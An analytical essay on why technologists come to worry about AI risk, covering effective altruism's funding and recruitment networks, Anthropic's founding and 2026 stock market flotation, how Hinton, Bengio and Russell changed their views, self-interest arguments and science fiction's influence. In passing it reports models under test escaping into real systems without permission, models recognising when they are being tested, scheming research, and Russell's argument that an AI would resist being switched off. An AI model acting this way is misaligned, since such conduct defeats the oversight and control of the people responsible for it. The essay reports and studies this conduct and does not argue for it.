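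Other donors contribute, but many of them are also connected to effective altruism (EA). Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that government research agencies have little interest in this work, so non-profits turn to donors who fear advanced AI, and these donors very often have strong ties to EA. Effective altruists are a small part of global health and animal welfare, but they dominate AI safety, partly because they entered the field so early.

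### From student to employee

In its early years, the careers charity 80,000 Hours sometimes advised people to earn a lot and give it away. MacAskill put this idea to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, and it shaped Bankman-Fried's career in finance and cryptocurrency. For AI risk, the charity came to recommend working on the problem directly. Its job board has advertised posts at non-profits and in government, and also at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has helped to staff companies whose products it considers dangerous.

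University groups are often the first step into AI safety. Students read the standard books together, take an introductory course from an organisation such as BlueDot Impact, and apply for a fellowship that pairs them with an established researcher. The best-known fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative who were running its forerunner as a side project. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with about a hundred fellows, and admits 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

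*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and the like. The author used an AI tool to help find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website. One commenter objected that this method misses academics who do AI safety work under another name. Another, whose centre was listed with 25 workers, thought perhaps a quarter of them should have been counted. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list. The total could easily be wrong by several hundred, but errors of this kind are too small to explain the growth.

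Even after a generous upward correction to the headcount, the AI safety profession is tiny compared with the millions of people who write software. EA's recruiting can explain a good deal about who works full-time on AI safety, but much less about why an engineer at an ordinary technology company finds the danger from AI plausible.

### What Ahmed and her colleagues studied

The most detailed academic account of the field's growth is a 2024 article by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues in the journal *First Monday*. They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and maintain the AI safety community. They began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and then looked at the people, forums and institutions connected to them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their study as an ethnography, a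 close description of how a group lives and works.

Ahmed and colleagues call the group an epistemic community, meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members want the same outcome, as members of an ordinary campaign do, but they also agree on what counts as a good reason. A statistical forecast or a long forum post may persuade them as much as a journal article would.

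The article describes four ways the community sustains itself. One is online community-building through web forums and career advice, which lets newcomers find the argument, people who take it seriously and job openings on the same few websites. A second is forecasting, which estimates when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects superhuman AI in five years rather than fifty has a reason to change jobs now instead of finishing a doctorate first.

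Many AI safety research papers first appear on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where colleagues respond within days. Transformer reports that newcomers must win "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working professionally on the subject does not qualify them. Publishing this way is quick and lets people without degrees take part, but it means the community judges its own work.

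The fourth is prize competitions. In 2022 Nick Beckstead announced that the Future Fund would pay between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange before the contest closed, and Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest that drew 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a tournament in which skilled forecasters had rated the danger from AI much lower than specialists did. Such prizes can attract critics, but the funder still chooses the question and the judges.

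The ideas also reach people outside forums such as LessWrong, and a technologist who has never visited one could pick up the worry from a news site. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that in recent years about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's list of the most influential in AI have come from AI safety.

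This is good evidence about how the field works, but much weaker evidence about why any particular person joined. The researchers observed people already in the field, and didn't follow a similar group who encountered the same forums but didn't join. They also started from a list of grants from an EA fund, which may overstate EA's importance. Such a list will include many people with EA money, but is less likely to lead to an independent academic who came to worry about AI through her own research.

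In Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors in 2022 why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved within a year. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt and the Future Fund's staff resigned, but the community kept growing, so it evidently didn't depend on him. It is harder to tell whether it depended on EA money in general, because Open Philanthropy kept funding it, and the release of ChatGPT that same month gave people a new reason to think about AI.

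Ahmed has since begun conducting interviews, which can get closer to individual motives, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk on her preliminary findings. She told Overthink that most of the people she has interviewed are very earnest, that not all of them call themselves effective altruists, and that many seem to want company in which they can discuss these ideas without stigma. She has met people wearing EA clothing who said they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors took Future Fund money to get out of a term's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Counting all these people as converts would exaggerate what the movement had done.

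### A small world

Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society who co-edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's article, described the recruitment to Hendrix as a funnel that pulls scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. He objects partly because a fellowship that brings one set of ideas into a congressional office takes up attention that other ideas might have received.

Transformer reaches a similar conclusion more sympathetically. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's research centre and hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Christiano is married to a former senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife now works at MATS, which his organisation funds. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices and houses. Most small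 professions have some such ties, and trust helps when people are in a hurry. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet".

Mistakes can spread as easily as good ideas. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one method of working out what goes on inside a neural network "misguided", and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its developers, compare the field to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, whose researchers badly wanted to find language and saw it too readily. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that researchers publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders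 can challenge them.

The 1,100 professionals trained on the same courses and applied to the same few funders, so an outsider who counts them is counting far fewer than 1,100 independent opinions.

### Anthropic

The movement's influence on a company is easiest to see at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had fallen out personally.

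The founders' ties to EA go back much further. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of a pledge to donate a tenth of one's income, run by Ord and MacAskill's charity Giving What We Can. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was then engaged to Daniela Amodei. He later married her, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

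Much of Anthropic's early money came from the same people. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded, led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round, in 2022. Anthropic set up a trust that can choose some of its directors, and the first five trustees included Christiano and the head of an umbrella organisation for EA charities.

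Nolan writes that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA. The company had a safety team before it had a product. These people got an argument for AI safety from the movement, and they also met their future cofounders and investors through it.

The founders don't embrace the label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. She may be sincere, since plenty of people agree with effective altruists and give money as they do without wanting the name. But her disclaimer is hard to take at face value given her connections, and after Bankman-Fried's fraud a company had good commercial reasons to avoid the name. The pledge and the 2017 disclosure are better evidence of what influenced the founders, because they date from a time when nobody had much reason to exaggerate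 or hide the connection.

EA is less clearly the source of Dario Amodei's worry about AI. He was already a working AI researcher by the time Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, and in 2016 he was a lead author of a widely read paper on practical safety problems. EA may have taught him to ask which problem mattered most, and his own work may have pointed him to AI safety.

In 2026 many of Anthropic's old allies turned against it. The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). More than a hundred protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on AI building more powerful AI on its own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September, was among them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,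 told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed".

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post from October, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He also thinks its leaked draft of an AI law would have overridden so many state laws that it was not clearly better than no law at all. In his view, people will think well of Anthropic if they believe AI safety mainly calls for competence and good intentions, but not if they believe it is much harder than that.

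Anthropic answers that somebody has to show that a careful company can succeed. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safe. Dario Amodei said before ringing the opening bell that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start". Critics of EA draw the opposite lesson to the protesters. Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the IPO has made a great many effective altruists, open or otherwise, extremely rich.

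The two sides in this rift share a background, belong to the same movement and fear the same technology, but they disagree about whether people who fear it should build it. EA's influence therefore can't explain which side anyone took. It also explains less and less about who works at Anthropic. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, several times the estimated size of the whole AI safety field in 2025, so most of them must have come from outside the field.

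### Would they have come anyway?

EA may only have attracted people who would have worried about AI anyway. Everyone who applies to MATS already wants to work on AI safety, and the program selects the few who are most motivated and able. If 80% of them stay in the field, they might have done so without the program.

A better test would compare the last applicants a fellowship accepted with the first it turned down, since the two groups should be nearly alike. Suppose 80% of the barely accepted and 70% of the barely rejected were working in AI safety three years later. The fellowship would then have made the difference for about one in ten of the barely accepted. The success rate of alumni alone doesn't show whether the effect was that size, much larger or zero.

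The reply is that receptive people had been around for decades and had done very little. I. J. Good and Bill Joy warned of the danger but then returned to other work, because they lacked an employer who would pay them to address it. On this view, EA let people who were already worried act on their concern without giving up a salary. The people Ahmed met who wanted companionship more than doctrine fit this account well.

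Berger's letter complicates this reply. He recalls that a shortage of talent and uncertainty about what to do held the funder back in the early years. If many willing researchers had only been waiting for someone to pay them, the first rich donor should have found them quickly. Either fewer people were receptive than the reply implies, or they didn't yet have the skills. In both cases the student groups and fellowships deserve more credit, because they had to produce candidates before anyone could hire them.

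But the biggest rush into AI safety came after the jobs, forums and career advice already existed. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, when the public could first see what large language models do.

Berger himself is a good example. He spent most of his years at the funder on global health and American policy. He was glad that colleagues worked on AI, but at first he doubted that it was as important or as tractable as they believed. He knew the arguments, used the framework every day and worked with the people who had done most to spread the worry. He writes that he kept half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that his view changed as the years passed without a slowdown.

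## Two rival explanations: experience of AI systems, and self-interest

Alexander Berger came round to AI safety because AI kept improving, and some of the field's leading researchers give similar accounts of themselves. According to the experience explanation, technologists worry because the systems they build or use turned out far more capable than they expected, or because they have watched those systems misbehave. If so, childhood reading and friends in effective altruism matter much less than the other explanations imply.

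### What three professors say changed their minds

In 2015 a reporter from the *New Yorker* heard Geoffrey Hinton talk with Nick Bostrom at a meeting of the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he expected the kind of AI Bostrom had in mind no sooner than 2070, and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why Hinton was doing the research in that case. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

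Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, as Ball recalls in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for *Prospect*. Hinton, who was 75, also said he was getting too old for technical work. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but that he no longer thought so. On Twitter he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

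He gives two reasons for the change. One is how well language models had begun to perform. It struck him that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He also tried a puzzle on OpenAI's GPT-4 about a house whose rooms are white, blue or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

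Hinton's other reason is an argument about hardware, which he reached while trying to design computers that would use as little power as a brain. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each read a different thousand books. Each copy works out how its connection strengths should change, and the copies average their changes, so every copy benefits from a million books. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to pass on what they know in sentences, which is very slow. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind.

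So he had observed only part of what alarmed him. Engineers had been able to copy neural networks for decades, but this seems to have frightened him only once the networks were good. In these accounts he doesn't credit a novel, a movement or Bostrom. Yet he had discussed the subject with Bostrom eight years earlier and was already gloomy about it, which is hard to reconcile with his recollection in Toronto that he had always expected cleverer machines to be a good thing. The clearest change between 2015 and 2023 is in how soon he expected those machines to arrive.

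Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT came out. In the spring of 2023 he signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause. He wrote on his blog that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, and that he did so because progress had been unexpectedly fast.

Bengio also cites his family, saying that he thought about his young grandson and could not be sure the boy would have a life in twenty years. This concern may well explain why he rearranged his working life around the danger, but it can't be why he found the danger plausible, since plenty of people have grandchildren and don't worry about AI.

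Bengio, too, already knew the argument. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator", which started a long dispute on Facebook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued there that even a machine told only to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't do so once it's off. Bengio joined in and asked LeCun for his answer to Russell's point. He took the question seriously then, but didn't make it the centre of his work until ChatGPT was released.

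Russell himself began with a question, in a section headed "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, published in the mid-1990s. The section reaches no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible* he recalls a 2013 talk he gave at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, in which he asked what the biggest event in the future of humanity might be. His candidates included an asteroid that kills everyone, a cure for ageing and the arrival of a superior alien civilisation, and he chose the success of AI. He compared his colleagues' attitude to receiving an email from aliens saying they would land in thirty to fifty years, and replying with an out-of-office message.

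Nothing AI could do in 2013 resembled what alarmed Hinton and Bengio ten years later. Image recognition had just improved sharply, but nobody could hold a conversation with a computer. Russell took his profession's stated aim literally and asked what would follow if it were achieved. He relies on Norbert Wiener's warning that we should be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, and he treats films mainly as a distraction. In a 2014 article about the danger, he, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists begin with the film *Transcendence* and warn readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction because of it.

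Russell's case shows that a technologist can come to worry about AI through reasoning alone, without seeing an impressive system. Hinton's and Bengio's cases suggest that the reasoning often has little effect until such systems exist. Both had met the argument years earlier, and better systems mostly persuaded them that it applied to their own lifetimes. But seeing better systems can't be enough by itself, because LeCun saw the same ones and was not alarmed.

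None of the three credits science fiction in these accounts. This is only weak evidence against the shared-background explanation, since people explaining a change of mind in 2023 will naturally talk about what happened that year.

### Watching AI misbehave

The competence of AI systems alarmed Hinton and Bengio. Engineers who work with AI in 2026 can also point to cases of models misbehaving. That summer, within roughly a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

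Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, gives this kind of experience as a reason for leaving. He told Mills (2026), in a *Scoop* interview, that models which know they are being tested used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He added that the recent incidents had made the danger evident. Mills describes his breaking point as AI getting harder to monitor while the companies were under growing pressure to win.

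The experience explanation is most convincing for people who deal with such behaviour every week, because they don't need a novel to make it vivid.

Engineers have to extrapolate a long way from an AI that breaks into a server to one that nobody can ever stop, and two engineers who read the same incident report may extrapolate differently. One may see a machine pursuing its objective past the limits its makers set, while the other sees a badly configured test. Safety researchers also design experiments to provoke misconduct, so much of the most alarming experience comes to people who were already worried enough to seek it out. The results are still real, but it is harder to tell whether the experience produced the worry.

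### The same present and a different future

An Anthropic survey tests part of this explanation. In August 2026, the company's researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults.

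Park (2026) describes the study's questions in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary. Respondents considered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. They were to judge only what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use it. The staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do now.

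The two groups agree about what AI can do now, but their expectations for its future differ by 52 percentage points. Something besides their view of today's AI must account for the gap, such as how fast they think AI has been improving or what they believed before they ever used it.

Sacher and colleagues think the two groups experience AI's capabilities differently, and they have some evidence. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic is also a very unusual place to work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week.

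This suggests a better version of the experience explanation, in which technologists take up AI safety because they have watched AI change. A shop manager and an Anthropic engineer may agree that AI can write a competent program. But the engineer has also seen last year's model fail at jobs that this year's model does easily, and expects a similar improvement next year.

The survey can't separate that from selection, though. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, and the company chooses among them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Someone who thinks AI is a passing fashion would struggle to sound committed in that interview. Employees may also own shares that will be worth more if the optimistic forecasts come true.

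Anthropic could help settle this with a fairly simple study that asks recruits the same questions on the day they accept a job and again a year later. If 90% of them already expected Nobel-level AI when they accepted, working at the company can't have done much to produce that expectation. If the figure rose from 50% to 90%, experience (or the influence of colleagues) would explain most of the increase.

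The percentages are a little rough. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. The staff weren't given a "don't know" option and could only skip the question. Counting the undecided would cut the public's 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

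The pollsters happened to repeat the questions with 7,613 adults on 17–24 September, just after Coxon's resignation had filled the news with talk of extinction. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen five points to 44%. Other events in those weeks, or chance, may explain some of the rise. But if hearing about insiders' experience could replace having it, one would expect a larger increase.

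None of these figures measures worry. A Nobel-level discovery might be a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so an effective accelerationist would happily say yes to the question. When the researchers fed people's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy, the median adult's answers implied that US output would grow by 5.4% in 2030, while the median employee's implied an enormous boom, with growth of 17.1%. To fear losing control of AI, a person must also think that its makers may fail to give it the right goals or to correct it later, and the published comparison doesn't cover that.

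The public can worry about AI without expecting it to become capable enough to win a Nobel Prize. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in November and December 2025. More than half feared that people would lose their jobs and their independent thinking to AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. These fears are about what employers and users will do with AI.

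### The case that the worry pays

Other writers think insiders are motivated less by what they have seen than by what they gain. James O'Sullivan, who teaches at University College Cork, argued this in Noema in December 2025, writing of OpenAI, "And that is really what all this is about — profit." AI companies have very high valuations and no steady record of profit. O'Sullivan argues that investors may stop applying the ordinary tests of a business to a company if they believe it is building humanity's last invention.

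He thinks the usual forecast, that human-level AI will arrive in five to twenty years, is convenient for the same reason, since that is soon enough to justify investing now but too far off for anyone to be held accountable for it yet. He also believes that safety teams, often staffed by sincere believers, give their employers "moral cover". Once a company's researchers are publishing papers on how to prevent extinction, a regulator who asks about bias or working conditions seems to be raising minor issues.

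In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) asks who benefits from such stories. He wrote it two days after President Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would officially be called "super intelligence". He thinks Trump's story, in which AI is an instrument of American power, is losing to the story that AI may exterminate humanity. He says the AI companies' own leaders encouraged the second story, and that it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

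Merchant finds a precedent in the name of the field. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he and his colleagues were trying to get money for their 1956 summer study, and an earlier, duller proposal had failed. The story shows that a grand description can raise funds. But McCarthy also sincerely believed in what the term described, and spent the rest of his career trying to build intelligent machines.

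Concern about AI safety might also benefit large companies financially, by leading to regulation that burdens their smaller competitors more. Suppose a new law requires every developer of advanced AI to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. The tests would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models, and critics promptly accused him of trying to shut out competitors.

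O'Sullivan instead writes that the role of humanity's guardian happens to require "minimal regulation", along with huge investment and concentrated power. So in one version of the self-interest argument, companies talk about extinction to obtain regulation, and in another they do it to avoid regulation. Either could be true of a particular company at a particular time. But a critic who accepts both can explain any position a company takes, so they should say in advance which position would count against the theory.

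The other reward is status. A programmer who may be helping to save the world stands out from the thousands who improve chatbots, and gets invited to summits. O'Sullivan observes that young researchers choose their subjects according to where the money and prestige are. Status could influence even people who own no shares, including academics and the staff of non-profits.

Ball has a subtler account, which doesn't require anyone to lie. He argues that the technology companies cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and did so so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". He thinks they imply that AI is dangerous because their special genius produced it. He wants journalists to question this framing instead of debating probabilities, and complains that they treated Coxon, a junior researcher, as an authority simply because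 he had worked on the technology.

Ball is probably right that the belief can be flattering. But flattery and profit explain why people would exaggerate AI's power better than they explain why anyone would warn that it might cause human extinction. A company could advertise AI's power by promising to cure cancer, and many do. The warning is also risky for the companies because it gives their opponents an argument. Fortune reports that Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the builders' own fears when he said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

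### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and what might go wrong with it. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its November 2026 flotation, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still valued the company at about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading, though that later fell towards $1 trillion.

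The law helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus warns of existential risk. American investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's leaders had also talked about existential risk in public for years, so leaving it out would have looked very odd. A critic can easily read the warning as bold advertising, and a sympathetic reader might take it as proof of candour, since few businesses tell their investors that the product may end the world, but both readings give too little weight to the law.

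The prospectus is therefore poor evidence of why anybody at Anthropic worries. It does show that a company can state the worry plainly and still sell its shares at an enormous price. Nobody can say whether the warning raised that price or just didn't lower it, because there is no otherwise identical company that left the warning out.

### People who paid for it

If people say they worry about AI out of self-interest, those who would lose by saying so should mostly keep quiet. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the best-known counterexample. His post on X accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He had been at the company for only four months, and Mills reports that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, so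 he gave up his stake about ten weeks before the company went public.

Self-interest can't be entirely ruled out in Coxon's case. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his former employer, which might gain if the public came to think of AI as all-powerful. However, he accused OpenAI in the same post, and a pause on superintelligence would hurt the company badly. He also became famous, with more than 100 million views overnight and television appearances, but he may not have foreseen that, since most people who resign in a social media post are soon forgotten.

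Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and believed this would cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms, so he kept the shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused.

Some people criticise their employer while still working there. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate might conceivably be useful as marketing, but a company would hardly want a senior scientist to say, two months before its flotation, that it had no plan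 for the danger.

These people show that at least some of the worry is sincere. It is unclear how much, since very few of Anthropic's employees have resigned in protest. Axios reports that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Knowing that a belief is sincere also doesn't tell us where it came from. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that he feared what competition would make it do later. His fear is partly a prediction about companies under pressure, which he could have made without seeing an unreleased model.

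Timing is a more serious problem for the self-interest explanation. Wiener and I. J. Good gave their warnings decades before anyone could use them to sell shares, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea back to the 1950s. Yudkowsky lost standing when he took up the issue. Russell spoke at Dulwich in 2013, three years before Open Philanthropy granted about $5.5 million to his research centre. The grant may have kept him working on AI safety, but it came too late to explain why he started.

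Self-interest can also give a senior AI researcher a reason to stay calm. Hinton told the *New York Times* that a part of him now regretted his life's work, a conclusion few people want to reach at 75. Bengio has written that researchers, himself included, have a psychological interest in believing that their work does good. If people tend to believe what suits them, Hinton and Bengio should have stayed calm, but both became more worried.

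### Why a company repeats what its staff believe

Much of the dispute over self-interest comes from confusing why a researcher came to believe that AI is dangerous with why her employer publishes that belief on its website. Her belief has to be explained by her own history, including what she read, whom she met and what she saw a model do, whereas money is an obvious part of the company's reason for publishing it. Similarly, an insurance company advertises the danger of house fires to sell policies, but the firefighter in the advertisement may have learned about that danger by fighting fires.

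Economists call alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists". Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 to describe American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they could sell more illegal whiskey. Marc Andreessen applied it to AI in 2023. His Baptists are people who fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who hope regulation will protect them from competitors. He attacked both groups but accepted that the Baptists' fear is sincere.

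O'Sullivan's best evidence concerns companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them all. Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. The episode shows that investors and staff could defeat a board whose job was to restrain the company. O'Sullivan also takes it as proof that "it was never about saving humanity", but what the employees thought about the danger is less clear. The board never told them that Altman had made extinction more likely, and some may have believed that keeping OpenAI together under him was safer than moving its staff to Microsoft.

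A company can also choose which of its employees' sincere beliefs to publish. Suppose a hundred researchers each write down what they think about AI, and the communications staff publish the ten statements that most improve the company's reputation. All ten are sincere, but someone who reads only those ten will get a false idea of what the hundred think. Official blog posts and founders' speeches are therefore poor evidence of how people came to worry about AI, and what those people said or wrote before an AI company hired them is much better evidence.

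## Does reading science fiction change what scientists do?

In August 2022 Willard McCarty, who edits the journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*, asked a scholarly mailing list for comprehensive studies of the relationship between AI and science fiction. Baker, Royar and Schaffer (2022) replied in *artificial intelligence and science fiction* with a list of novels, a 1970 film and a magazine article about the language model GPT-3.

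People have said for decades that science fiction shapes science, but few have checked. The shared-background explanation holds only if the claim is true and the influence produces worry as well as a wish to build robots.

### Twenty AI researchers

McCarty's journal had just published *What AI researchers read*, one of the few direct attempts to answer this question. Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the interviews with existing evidence. They call it a pilot study. They found that literature plays a part in six areas of the field: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of possible futures.

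Career choice matters most here. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher who largely credited Asimov's robot stories for an ambition to specialise in cognitive robotics and become, in Dillon's words, "the real Susan Calvin". Calvin is the robot psychologist in *I, Robot*, and she spends much of her time working out why machines with built-in safety rules are misbehaving. She seems the fictional character most likely to lead a reader into AI safety, but this researcher went into robotics.

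The influence on research itself seems smaller. A network technology researcher recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their ideas. Another researcher, who works on computers that respond to human emotion, said that Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of how people behave.

One of Britain's major AI research centres has named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher told the interviewers that she took this as a signal that she ought to read them. Her work in AI led her to the books, so a survey recording that she reads Banks would not be evidence that he helped draw her into the field. Dillon sees another danger in such customs, that a shared taste for novels mainly by white Anglo-American men may keep some people out.

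The researchers' examples were less predictable when they discussed ethics. One had found Andrei Tarkovsky's films useful for thinking about minds, and another credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with helping to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. When they discussed what sort of society their research might lead to, they mostly drew on science fiction, mentioning Banks's Culture and Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about settling Mars, though one proposed the Bloomsbury group as a model for life after work.

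Making people afraid of AI is not one of the six roles. The interviewees said that frightening stories, including *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, sometimes influenced them. But they also saw such stories as something to deal with when they talked to the public, sometimes by explaining why the science is nothing like the film. A researcher who has spent years telling journalists that AI is not Skynet may well be harder to persuade of the danger than one who hasn't. Dillon doesn't describe anyone who took up AI safety because of a book.

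Twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists but not how common it is, and Dillon asks for larger studies to test the six categories. She is also sceptical of the best-known anecdotes. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. Marvin Minsky did try to realise one of Clarke's fictional ideas, a space elevator, and worked on it unsuccessfully for six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are "actually very rare" and often turn out to be wrong or less clear than they seemed.

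### Counting astronomers

*Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) reports two surveys of British astronomers. For one of them, in February 2021, Stanway used her University of Warwick research group's internal chat system to ask members whether they were fans of science fiction or had been inspired by it. Of about 45 regular users, 36 replied, and only seven (19%) said they were not fans. *Star Wars* was the favourite, with 21 votes, and *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who* had ten each.

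That question did not distinguish between liking science fiction and being influenced by it, so in July 2022 Stanway measured the two separately. At the UK National Astronomy Meeting, she put up a poster with an empty box and provided stickers. People placed a sticker higher in the box the more they loved science fiction, and further to the right the more they felt it had influenced their career or life choices. By Stanway's count, 223 of the 239 people who had placed stickers by the end of the week (93%) liked science fiction, and 164 (69%) felt it had influenced them. Sixty-six liked it but reported no influence. Six disliked it but said it had influenced them, perhaps because their annoyance at bad science on television led them to study real science.

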